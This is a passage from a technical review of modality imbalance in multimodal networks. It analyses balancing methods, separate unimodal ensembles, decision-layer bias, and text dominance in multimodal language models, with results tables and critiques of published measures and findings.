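Some of the largest gains shrink under stricter testing. *Fusion-Free Multimodal Classification with Heterogeneous Deep Ensembles* (Burenko and Vetrov, 2026) re-ran six methods on CREMA-D, first with the same actors in the training and test clips and then with different ones. Accuracy fell by 7 to 17 points when the actors differed. On this stricter test, a plain joint network and OGM both scored 56.7%, MMPareto scored 61.2%, and AUG, the best of the six, scored 65.0%. Balancing therefore improved accuracy by at most 8.3 points.

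In sentiment analysis, *The Illusion of Balanced Multimodal Sentiment Analysis* reports that the gains from balancing methods vanished when the researchers changed the optimizer, and that longer training did not restore them. The methods' estimates of each modality's contribution were too noisy to guide training, so the methods relied on a separate development set to correct their decisions.

Xu and colleagues also tested whether accuracy increases with balance. They varied the settings of two methods on CREMA-D and measured imbalance as the gap between the modalities' Shapley values. Accuracy rose as imbalance fell to what they call the "relative balance" point. Reducing imbalance further lowered accuracy, in some cases below that of plain joint training.

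They explain this by saying that modalities contain different amounts of information, so too much balancing undervalues the richer one. This may be true in general, but it fits CREMA-D poorly, because audio alone and video alone scored almost the same there (59.4% and 58.1%). A simpler possibility is that strong balancing damages the encoder that was ahead. The measure can't show whether this happened, because for two modalities it is the difference between the accuracy without one input and the accuracy without the other. That difference shrinks when the weaker modality improves, but also when the stronger one gets worse.

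Methods that balance the modalities better can also be more accurate. *Balancing Multi-modal Sensor Learning via Multi-objective Optimization* introduces a method called MIMO, which left a gap of about 3 points between the audio and video accuracies. MMPareto, the next most balanced method, left a gap of about 11 points and had lower joint accuracy than MIMO. Plain joint training overfitted the audio and scored below video alone. The comparison between MIMO and MMPareto shows only a correlation between balance and accuracy, because the two methods also differ in other ways.

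### Speeding up the weaker encoder

A method can also speed up the slower encoder instead of holding back the faster one. In *Probe-Guided Gradient Balancing for Multimodal Learning*, the researchers multiply the gradient of encoder m by

s = min(1 + α·w, 2), where w = (max P̄ − P̄ₘ) / (max P̄ − min P̄ + ε)

Here P̄ₘ is the running accuracy of the linear probe on that encoder, and ε is a small constant that prevents division by zero. The method is meant to fade out as the modalities become balanced. With two modalities, however, the weaker one has the same gap in the numerator and the denominator, so w is almost 1 unless the gap is about as small as ε. With α = 0.5, the weaker encoder's gradient grows by half whether it is 1 point behind or 30. Smoothing over time reduces this increase only if the encoders keep taking turns as the weaker one.

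The table gives accuracy in percent, averaged over five runs. The researchers sorted the datasets by the gap between the probes in ordinary joint training.

| Dataset | Plain joint | OGM-GE | Boost only | Boost and OGM-GE |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **High imbalance** | | | | |
| CREMA-D | 61.6 | 69.1 | 62.7 | 71.5 |
| CMU-MOSI | 72.4 | 72.7 | 71.9 | 72.6 |
| CH-SIMS | 70.4 | 72.5 | 69.8 | 72.4 |
| **Low imbalance** | | | | |
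| AVE | 86.5 | 87.0 | 87.4 | 87.2 |
| Kinetics-Sounds | 79.1 | 77.3 | 79.2 | 77.3 |
| Twitter15 | 66.6 | 66.3 | 66.9 | 66.6 |
| Sarcasm | 82.4 | 81.8 | 82.4 | 81.8 |

On CREMA-D, the combined method raised joint accuracy by 9.9 points and cut the gap between the two probes to 2.3 points, almost entirely by improving the video encoder. This is good evidence that an under-trained video encoder was lowering the network's accuracy. Most of the gain came from OGM-GE, though, and in a repeat of the comparison with 15 runs, the boost's own contribution fell from 2.3 points to 1.6. In these tests the network saw three frames of each clip. With a single frame, which contains less information about the emotion, the combined method gained only 2.4 points over plain training.

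A large gap between the probes did not reliably mean that balancing would help. The boost did not improve accuracy on the two sentiment datasets, CMU-MOSI and CH-SIMS, where text alone is almost as good as all the inputs together and the weaker encoders hardly changed. On the four low-imbalance datasets, the boost alone scored highest, but it beat plain training by only 0.04 to 0.9 points. Only the gain on AVE was clearly larger than the variation between runs.

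Slowing the stronger encoder can harm the network. When the researchers trained on AVE from random weights instead of pre-trained ones, the combined method scored 4.6 points below plain joint training, while the boost alone scored 0.4 points above it. AVE has only about 4,000 clips, and both encoders were probably under-trained, so holding back either one made the network worse.

### The case for unequal reliance

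Wei and colleagues began their argument against balance with a test on CREMA-D. In their joint network, the audio part was more accurate than the video part, although video was the better input when they trained on it alone. They then multiplied the audio encoder's gradient by five, which should have made the network worse if audio's lead were the problem, but the network's accuracy rose.

Another possible explanation for the result is that the original learning rate was too low for the audio encoder. With the optimizer used in the test, a gradient five times as large has much the same effect as a learning rate five times as high. Either way, the result shows that one modality can be ahead of the other and still be under-trained.

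Their theory treats the network as a weighted average of two predictors, f = w₁s₁ + w₂s₂, where the weights sum to one. The expected squared error of f has three parts: the square of its bias (its average error), its variance and noise that no predictor can remove. If the predictors' errors are independent, the variance is

Var(f) = w₁²·Var(s₁) + w₂²·Var(s₂)

and it is lowest when

w₁ / w₂ = Var(s₂) / Var(s₁)

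The predictor with the lower variance should have more weight. Suppose the variances are 1 for audio and 3 for video. The best weights are 0.75 for audio and 0.25 for video, which give a variance of 0.75. Equal weights give a variance of 1, no better than audio alone. Equal weights are best only when the variances are equal.

The argument for unequal reliance is stronger if the two predictors tend to make the same errors. If their errors have a covariance of 1, the best weight on audio in this example is 1, so the best predictor ignores the video.

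The theory is less convincing on bias. Wei and colleagues state that no pair of positive weights can remove the bias, so training has to reduce each modality's bias separately. This is true if both predictors err in the same direction, but if one is too high and the other too low by the same amount, equal weights cancel the bias. The weights that minimize total error therefore depend on bias as well as variance. The theory also describes how to weight finished predictions, while their method changes gradients during training, and the proof does not connect the two.

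The ARL method estimates each modality's variance from the entropy of its predictions, and uses the variances to set a target ratio for how much the network should depend on each modality. It then enlarges one modality's gradient to bring the current ratio closer to the target, and adds a loss for each modality alone. The table gives accuracy in percent.

| Dataset | Audio alone | Video alone | Plain joint | OGM-GE | MMPareto | ARL |
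|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CREMA-D | 57.3 | 62.2 | 58.8 | 64.3 | 70.2 | 76.6 |
| Kinetics-Sounds | 48.7 | 52.4 | 65.0 | 66.4 | 69.1 | 74.3 |
| AVE | 62.2 | 31.4 | 66.2 | 65.6 | 68.2 | 72.9 |

AVE is the most informative of these cases, because audio alone was twice as accurate as video alone. OGM-GE and two other methods that adjust gradients lowered joint accuracy on AVE by 0.5 to 2.5 points. During ARL training, the network settled into depending about three times as much on audio as on video. MMPareto still gained 2 points over plain training, so it was possible to help the video encoder without holding back the audio encoder.

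Tests on CREMA-D measured the parts of ARL separately. The unimodal losses alone raised accuracy from 58.8% to 67.2%, and the unequal gradients alone raised it to 70.2%. Together they raised it to 74.5%, and the full method, which also keeps the original gradient as a minimum, reached 76.6%. Part of ARL's gain therefore comes from training each encoder better, although its stated purpose is imbalance.

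Xiong, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Forced Modality Balance*, also argue for unequal contributions. They give each modality an "intrinsic information budget", which they estimate by training a unimodal network on it and measuring how confident its predictions are:

B = average of (1 − entropy of the prediction / log C)

where C is the number of classes. B is 1 if the network is always certain and 0 if it always guesses evenly. A softmax formula turns the values of B into shares that sum to one. With the temperature of 0.07 that they used, budgets of 0.9 and 0.8 become shares of 81% and 19%, so small differences in confidence have large effects.

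The budget measures confidence on the training examples, not how informative a modality is. The video-only network of Du and colleagues was right on 99.5% of its training clips but only 24% of new ones. A network like that could be almost certain on its training data, and its modality could then receive nearly the same budget as a much more useful one.

Their method, IIBalance, uses the budgets in both training and prediction. During training, it pulls the weaker modality's features towards the stronger modality's average features for each class, and the pull is stronger when the difference in budgets is larger. For each prediction, it weights the modalities by their budgets and by each one's uncertainty on that example, which gives the weaker modality less weight.

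IIBalance reached 76.0% accuracy on Kinetics-Sounds, compared with 64.6% for plain joint training, 86.5% compared with 70.8% on CREMA-D, and 78.2% compared with 69.7% on AVE. A gradient method called GGDM scored higher on CREMA-D, at 87.1%, although the paper describes IIBalance as the best method on all three datasets. Video accuracy improved most, rising from 38.6% to 80.6% on CREMA-D, while audio accuracy rose from 62.0% to 68.5%.

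Replacing the budgets with equal ones lowered accuracy by only 0.8 to 1.4 points, while removing the help for the weaker encoder lowered it by 2.7 to 4.1. The unequal budgets therefore account for a small part of the gain. (By the published formulas, equal budgets would also switch off that help, yet the version with equal budgets scored higher than the version without the help. The researchers must have set its strength differently for this test.)

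These two studies make a good case that a network should not have to rely equally on its inputs. They do not show that under-trained encoders are harmless, because the methods in both also train each encoder more thoroughly.

### Training the networks separately

If joint training holds encoders back, one remedy is to avoid it. Burenko and Vetrov train each unimodal network on its own and average the networks' scores. To keep the comparison fair, they match the number of parameters, so they compare one audio network and one video network with a late-fusion network with one encoder of each kind.

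They first tested this on artificial data made from CIFAR-100, a set of small photographs in 100 classes. Each example pairs two different photographs of the same class, treating each as a modality. To weaken one modality, they gave it fewer photographs and reused them. The table gives accuracy in percent. The last two columns compare the stronger modality's encoder inside the joint network with a network trained on that modality alone.

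| Share of photographs (weaker / stronger) | Late fusion | Two networks on the stronger modality | One network on each | Stronger encoder, joint network | Stronger modality alone |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5% / 95% | 34.0 | 78.5 | 74.1 | 18.9 | 76.3 |
| 10% / 90% | 51.5 | 77.9 | 78.4 | 37.6 | 75.8 |
| 20% / 80% | 68.1 | 76.8 | 82.8 | 55.9 | 74.5 |
| 30% / 70% | 78.6 | 75.2 | 85.6 | 63.3 | 73.0 |
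| 50% / 50% | 82.5 | 70.5 | 86.9 | 61.8 | 68.1 |

In the first row, joint training ruined the encoder of the stronger modality. Each photograph in the weaker modality appears with about 19 different photographs in the stronger one, so the network can fit the training labels by memorising the weaker modality's small set of photographs. Little error then remains for training the stronger modality's encoder. All three conditions occur here at once, and forcing the network to rely more on the weaker input would be the wrong remedy.

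Under-training and lost accuracy can remain even when neither modality dominates. In the last row, the modalities had equal shares, but both encoders in the joint network were 6 to 8 points worse than networks trained alone, and the joint network was 4.4 points less accurate than the pair of separate networks.

On CREMA-D, with different actors in the training and test clips, separate audio and video networks together scored 71.1%, compared with 65.0% for AUG, the best balancing method, and 56.7% for a plain joint network. The numbers of parameters were equal, but the separate video networks trained for 256 epochs and the plain joint network for 64, which could explain part of the difference. On CIFAR-100 the training settings were the same.

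Training a separate network on each modality can also do worse than late fusion. When the researchers added heavy noise to one of two equally strong modalities, the pair of separate networks fell to 57.3%, while late fusion scored 70.2% and two networks on the clean modality scored 71.7%, so giving the noisy input equal weight was worse than ignoring it. On the two-class version of CMU-MOSEI, one network each for text, audio and video scored 77.2%, against 80.0% for late-fusion networks of the same total size and 80.7% for three text networks.

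Burenko and Vetrov choose the number of networks for each modality in proportion to 1/l, where l is the validation loss of a unimodal network. With losses of 1 and 3 and room for four networks, the better modality gets three and the other gets one. Like the theory of Wei and colleagues, this rule gives more weight to the more reliable input. When the inputs are very uneven, it uses only the stronger modality in a small ensemble and adds the weaker one as the ensemble grows, which matched the best choice in most of their tests.

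Averaging the scores of separate networks cannot reproduce an XOR rule, however well each network is trained. On Hateful Memes, where captions and pictures can change each other's meaning, the late-fusion network scored 72.4%, against 71.3% for text alone and 51.4% for images alone, and it beat the ensembles. But the advantage may not come from combining the inputs, since that network's text encoder scored 72.2% on its own. Burenko and Vetrov suggest that the image may only have slowed overfitting on the text.

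### A bias in the final layer

A network can have good encoders and still favour one modality. Ma and Chen (2025), in *Revisit Modality Imbalance at the Decision Layer*, found that networks trained on CREMA-D and Kinetics-Sounds favoured audio even after extensive pre-training and balanced optimisation. They attribute the bias to differences between the modalities' features and between their classifier weights.

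For example, suppose the audio part of the score prefers anger to joy by 3 points, and the video part prefers joy to anger by 1. The network answers "anger", even if the video is right more often on clips like this one. A probe on the video encoder would not reveal this, because the fault, if it is one, lies in the size of the scores. Invented network C was in this situation, since its video encoder was fine but its accuracy collapsed without audio. Du and colleagues trained a joint classifier on two frozen unimodal encoders, and their experiment also suggests that the classifier is a separate source of imbalance.

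*Unbiased Dynamic Multimodal Fusion* tries to correct the imbalance when the network makes a prediction. Its method removes each modality in turn, measures how much the scores change, and gives less weight to the modality that changes them more. If both inputs are equally clean, and removing audio changes the scores by 6 points in total while removing video changes them by 2, audio features get a weight of 0.25 and video features 0.75. In a simple late-fusion network, this makes reliance on the two modalities exactly equal, because 6 × 0.25 = 2 × 0.75.

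The method also estimates the noise in each input and gives noisy inputs less weight. This matters because equal reliance is a poor target when the video is uninformative, but a clear picture of a blank wall is uninformative without being noisy. The assumption also conflicts with ARL, although Shicai Wei is the first author of both papers.

Whether the audio bias is a fault depends on how reliable the audio is. One could test this by freezing both encoders and refitting the classifier on clips that the encoders did not see in training. If the new classifier gives the video more weight and is more accurate on a third set of clips, the original classifier relied too much on audio. If the new classifier still favours audio, the bias was justified.

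## Text dominance in multimodal language models

Most of the networks discussed so far learned to use all their inputs in the same training run. Multimodal language models, such as chatbots that accept pictures, learn text first. Developers train a language model on a vast amount of text, then connect it to an encoder for images, video or sound that was trained on far less data. Researchers call it text dominance when the finished model relies mostly on its text input.

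### A modality with a head start

A language model receives its input as a sequence of tokens, which in text are words or parts of words. An image encoder turns a picture into hundreds or thousands of tokens, and a small network called the projector converts them to the format of the text tokens. The language model then processes the image and text tokens as one sequence and writes its answer one token at a time.

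The explanation that the first modality leaves too little error still applies, because a language model can often guess the answer from the question, which leaves little error for learning to use the picture. Tang and colleagues' theory that training the stronger modality first widens the gap also suggests that text will dominate, although they tested it on audio and video.

The theories of learning speed and modality competition apply less directly to multimodal language models. Both theories assume small random starting weights and say that the data or chance determines which modality dominates, but developers choose which modality these models learn first. An under-trained encoder is also a less likely fault, because the image encoder is already trained and developers often leave its weights unchanged. A fault is more likely in the projector or in the layers that read the image tokens.

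Tests for modality imbalance also differ for multimodal language models. The text usually contains the question, so an image-only network is not a sensible comparison. Text without a picture is familiar input for a language model, so a missing-image test is less likely to fail just because the input is strange. A model that relies heavily on text may be using the wording of the question, written evidence such as a caption, or facts it memorised from its training text.

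### What the head start does in a small model

Huang and colleagues tested the effect of training on one modality first, using the small transformers described earlier, which are trained to do in-context learning. Each input held eight labelled examples followed by an unlabelled one, and every example paired an item from modality 1 with an item from modality 2. They first trained a two-layer network on modality 1 alone, with 8,192 classes, so that memorising the classes was harder than using the labelled examples. They then added modality 2 through a projector and continued training. The network still learned to do the task with both modalities, even with only 256 classes in modality 2.

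The finished network scored 96.7% with both modalities, 33.6% when zeros replaced modality 2, and 6.3% when zeros replaced modality 1. The network therefore used both modalities, but without modality 1 it did no better than guessing among modality 2's 16 labels. Part of both drops may come from the zeros, which were unlike any of its training inputs.

When the researchers trained a network on both modalities from the start, the asymmetry reversed. In these runs, each class in the input appeared four times. With 2,048 classes in modality 2, accuracy stayed between 56% and 59% however many classes modality 1 had. With 8,192 classes in modality 2, it was between 88% and 96%. The researchers attribute the reversal to the order of items in the input. Each label came directly after the modality 2 item, so the easiest rule to learn was to look one position back. Which modality dominated depended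 on the training schedule and the layout of the input, not on anything special about the modality.

The matching relies on two kinds of attention head. A previous-token head copies information from an item to the label after it, and an induction head finds the example that matches the new item and retrieves its label. Disabling the strongest previous-token head lowered accuracy from 97% to 20%, and disabling the strongest induction head lowered it to 6%. Training on modality 2 mostly sharpened the induction head and left the copying step as it was.

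Huang and colleagues found signs of the same inheritance in Qwen2.5-VL-3B, a vision-language model from 2025. Seven of its ten strongest previous-token heads were among the 20 strongest in the text-only model it was built from. Disabling the top five heads of each kind lowered its accuracy on a two-choice image task from 74% to 56%, close to the chance level of 50%, though the test had only 50 questions. The image task thus relied on heads that had formed during text training, but this does not mean the answers depended on text, because the same heads can match images.

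### Counting attention

Wu, Tang and colleagues (2025), in *When Language Overrules*, looked for text dominance in the attention weights of nine models, with ten pairings of model and benchmark. The inputs besides text were images, video, audio, time series and graphs (networks of linked items). For every token that a model writes, each attention head assigns weights to the earlier tokens. The researchers averaged these weights over heads and over a few layers, and rescaled them to sum to one over the input. Their main measure, the Modality Dominance Index, is

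MDI = (A_T / N_T) / (A_O / N_O)

where A_T and A_O are the total attention on text and on the other input, and N_T and N_O are the numbers of tokens in each. Suppose a question has 100 tokens, a picture has 900, and each receives half the attention. The average text token then gets nine times as much as the average picture token, so the index is 9. A second measure divides the text's share of the attention by its share of the tokens, which gives 0.5/0.1 = 5.

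The table gives results for the last two layers.

| Model | Other input | Text tokens | Other tokens | MDI | Attention on the other input |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-VL-7B | Image | 119 | 3,584 | 33.1 | 54% |
| LLaVA-1.5-7B | Image | 117 | 576 | 15.6 | 28% |
| VideoLLaMA3-7B | Video | 15 | 2,339 | 157.5 | 51% |
| Qwen2-Audio-7B | Audio | 71 | 80 | 1.2 | 49% |
| ChatTS-14B | Time series | 67 | 33 | 3.5 | 8% |
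| GraphGPT-7B | Graph | 597 | 25 | 0.2 | 14% |

By the index, text dominates in every case except with graphs. It usually dominates more in later layers than in the first ones. For Qwen2.5-VL-7B, the index rose from 2.3 in the first two layers to 21.1 in the middle layers and 33.1 in the last ones. In the two larger versions of that model, it peaked in the middle layers. One published value looks wrong. The main results list a late-layer index of 28.39 for Kimi-VL, another image model, but the index calculated from the average weights in the appendix is about 2.8, so a decimal point may be misplaced.

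The attention shares in the last column sometimes conflict with the index. Qwen2.5-VL-7B and VideoLLaMA3-7B put more than half of their attention on the image or video, although their index is far above 1. In GraphGPT-7B, the text received 86% of the attention, although the index indicates graph dominance. The index compares attention per token, so it depends heavily on how many tokens an encoder uses for the same content.

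The researchers repeated the audio, time-series or graph tokens five and ten times without adding any content. Ten copies raised the index from 1.16 to 8.70 for audio, from 3.52 to 16.25 for time series, and from 0.20 to 1.35 for graphs. The researchers conclude that redundant tokens dilute attention and so strengthen text dominance. But if a model gave an input the same total attention and divided it among ten copies, the index would rise tenfold with no change in the input's influence. The published figures suggest that the input's total attention even grew. Multiplying the second measure by the text's share of the tokens gives the text's share of the attention. By this calculation, ten copies raised the share of attention on the time series from 8% to about 12% and on the graph from 14% to about 19%.

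### Whether attention shows reliance

A model relies on an input to the extent that its predictions change when the input is removed, and attention weights do not measure this. An attention head multiplies each weight by a vector computed from the token, so a small weight on a large vector can matter more than a large weight on a small one. Earlier layers can also copy image information into text tokens, so later layers can use the image by attending to text. Wu and colleagues describe their indices as diagnostic statistics, not causal measures.

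One of their own experiments shows how far the two can diverge. They sorted questions from MMMU-Pro, an image benchmark designed to exclude questions that text alone can answer, into five groups by LLaVA-1.5-7B's index, then compared the model's accuracy with and without the image.

| Group | Accuracy with image | Accuracy without image |
|---|---|---|
| Lowest MDI (0.7 to 1.8) | 15% | 20% |
| Highest MDI (6.0 to 15.6) | 30% | 10% |

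The researchers interpret this as misallocated attention, with the model attending least to the image when the image matters most. By the definition of reliance, however, the model relied most on the image where it scored as most text-dominant on the index, and using the image tripled its accuracy there. The groups may also be small, since every accuracy shown is a multiple of five points.

Deleting image tokens provides a second check on whether a high index harms the model. Removing 90% of them from LLaVA-1.5-7B lowered the late index from 15.6 to about 3.5, whether the researchers dropped tokens at random or kept those that the image encoder's own attention marked as important. Random deletion reduced accuracy from 33.2% to 30.3%, while selective deletion raised it to 33.7%. If the high index had been harming the model, a larger gain would be expected. The experiment shows that most of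 the image tokens were redundant for this benchmark, and selective deletion cut the response time from 0.42 to 0.12 seconds.

Attention does not always favour text. In three models built to reason about emotions, Huang, Han and colleagues (2026), in *Layer Roles Matter*, found that attention could concentrate on the audio, and that most of it stayed within each modality instead of crossing between them. In vision-language networks not built on a large language model, the dominant input varies with the data. Kwon, Kim and colleagues (2025), in *See-Saw Modality Balance*, blanked one input at a time and found that images mattered more on Food-101, text mattered more on Hateful Memes, and neither dominated on a set of film descriptions and posters. The Food-101 network of Eisenhardt and colleagues, however, did far better from text than from images, so the encoders and their pre-training can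 matter as much as the dataset.

### Questions that need both sound and video

*Towards Understanding Modality Interaction in Multimodal Language Models via Partial Information Decomposition* measures dependence more directly, because it starts from changes in a model's answers. The method treats the text as fixed and decomposes only what the video V and the audio A add:

I(Y; V, A | T) = U_video + U_audio + R + S

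T is the question, and Y is the model's answer rather than the true label. The four parts therefore describe how the model decides, whereas the earlier dataset estimates described where information about the true label lies. To see how a model answers without audio, the researchers replaced the audio tokens with random noise of the same average and spread. They did the same for video, then fed the three sets of predictions to BATCH, the estimator of Liang, Cheng and colleagues.

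They applied this to three models from 2025, using questions about videos of music performances. One group of 1,800 questions was meant to need both the audio and the visuals, for example whether the violin is playing the higher pitch.

| Model | Video only (U) | Audio only (U) | Synergy | Accuracy, both streams | Accuracy, audio removed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| VITA-1.5 7B | 1.35 | 0.60 | 0.22 | 57.8% | 56.2% |
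| Qwen2.5-Omni 3B | 1.25 | 0.55 | 0.21 | 52.0% | 50.0% |
| Qwen2.5-Omni 7B | 1.42 | 0.65 | 0.32 | 62.0% | 58.0% |

Information unique to the video was more than twice as large as information unique to the audio, and synergy was the smallest of the three. Shuffling the videos among questions hurt accuracy much more than shuffling the audio. The models could use sound, since removing the audio lowered accuracy by 13 to 26 points on a separate group of questions about sound. In the intermediate layers, video information also affected the answer earlier than audio information or synergy did.

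The researchers call this a "sensory synergy bottleneck". The ordering is more reliable than the amounts, because the parts for the largest model add up to 2.39 bits, but the paper's prompts offer two or four answer options, which allow at most two bits. The estimator, BATCH, also underestimated synergy on artificial data, so it may account for some of the shortage.

A model can also show low synergy while using both inputs well, as in tasks where each input supplies a different part of the answer. The small drop in accuracy without audio is stronger evidence that the models answered mostly from the video. It does not show whether they neglected useful sound or whether the video was enough for many of these questions. Asking people to answer the same questions with the sound off would help to distinguish these explanations.

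The same study tested 20 vision-language models with the images removed. On MMBench, text alone was enough to answer between 65% and 83% of the questions, so relying heavily on text is partly a sensible response to that benchmark. Without the images, Qwen2.5-VL-7B's score fell from 85.4% to 74.2%, while Gemma3-27B's fell only from 84.1% to 83.2%. On MMMU, a set of college-level questions, no model lost more than 2.3 points.

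The researchers then tried to reduce the reliance on text. They fine-tuned models on 3,000 examples, giving triple weight to those where the decomposition suggested the model could combine the inputs more than it did, and half weight to those it seemed to answer from text alone. On MMStar, a benchmark whose questions should need the image, Qwen2.5-VL-7B, which already combined its inputs, scored 64.3%, against 62.0% with equal weights. Gemma3-12B, which relied on text far more, dropped from 56.2% to 54.3% on MMStar and from 59.3% to 54.1% on MMMU.

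### When the picture and the text disagree

Some tests give the model conflicting evidence, so that the right response doesn't depend on which input is usually better. If a picture shows a red car and a caption describes a blue one, the model should report the conflict. Wu, Kale and Raghunathan (2025), in *Mitigating Modal Imbalance in Multimodal Reasoning*, built such cases from 500 photographs and questions in VQA, the balanced question-answering data. GPT-4o wrote a description that contradicted each photograph on the point the question was about. For comparison, the researchers also made conflicts between two texts and between two images, using an image generator for the second image. Another run of GPT-4o judged whether each answer mentioned the conflict.

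The multimodal models tested were GPT-4o, LLaVA-NeXT and Cambrian, all from 2024. Models reported conflicts within one modality up to 90% of the time, but as little as 3% of the time when the evidence was split between text and image. These extremes probably come from different comparisons, since the largest drop in the paper is 65%. Conflicts between two images were as easy to detect as conflicts between two texts, so weak image processing cannot be the main cause. Asking the models to report any conflicts, or asking directly whether the two sources agreed, raised the rates but did not close the gap. Conflicts between an English and a Chinese news report produced the same pattern, although both are text.

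Wu, Kale and Raghunathan propose that attention causes text dominance. They measured how much each source contributes to the model's internal state, which is stronger evidence than attention weights alone because it also reflects the content each token carries. Text contributed more than images. When they added a constant to the attention scores of the weaker source, detection of conflicts between text and image improved by 18%, but accuracy on two difficult visual benchmarks rose by only 1 and 2 points. Shifting attention towards the second source also helped when both sources were of the same kind, so part of the problem is a preference for whichever source comes first.

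One explanation of how training produces the imbalance depends on how attention weights are calculated. The model computes e^s from each token's score s, then rescales the results so that the weights sum to one. Suppose every image token's score is 3 points too low. In an image-only input, the error cancels in the rescaling, so training has nothing to correct. When the input also contains text, each image token gets e⁻³, or about a twentieth, of the weight it should have relative to a text token. Training on more examples of each modality alone would therefore not help.

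To test this, the researchers fine-tuned Qwen2.5-VL on the same text and image tasks in two ways. One version kept the tasks as separate examples. The other put a text task and an unrelated image task into each example and asked the model to answer both. Separate examples changed little, while combined ones reduced the imbalance by 34% and doubled the detection of conflicts, although none of the training examples contained a conflict. Accuracy rose by 1.2 to 4.4 points on four benchmarks. This resembles Ma and Narayanan's finding that only complete pairs teach a combination, though the paired tasks here were unrelated. One weakness of the cancellation argument is that ordinary image examples also contain text, namely the question. That text rarely competes with the picture as evidence, which may be why it does not correct the scores.

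As of mid-2026, newer models still have trouble when their inputs conflict. *C³PO* (August 2026), a benchmark that combines text, images, audio and video, includes cases where these contradict each other. It reports that leading models such as Gemini 3.1 Pro do much worse than people, and that smaller open models often fail badly when the conflict is explicit. Gemini generated the test cases, which may favour Google's models, and another language model judged the answers. Models in these tests can favour sound as well as text, so "text dominance" is too narrow a name for the bias. A model can also recall something less accurately in words than in images. *Modal Aphasia* (Aerni, Swanson and colleagues, 2025) found that ChatGPT-5 made errors on about 6% of the details when it drew famous film posters from memory, but on 45% when it described them in words.
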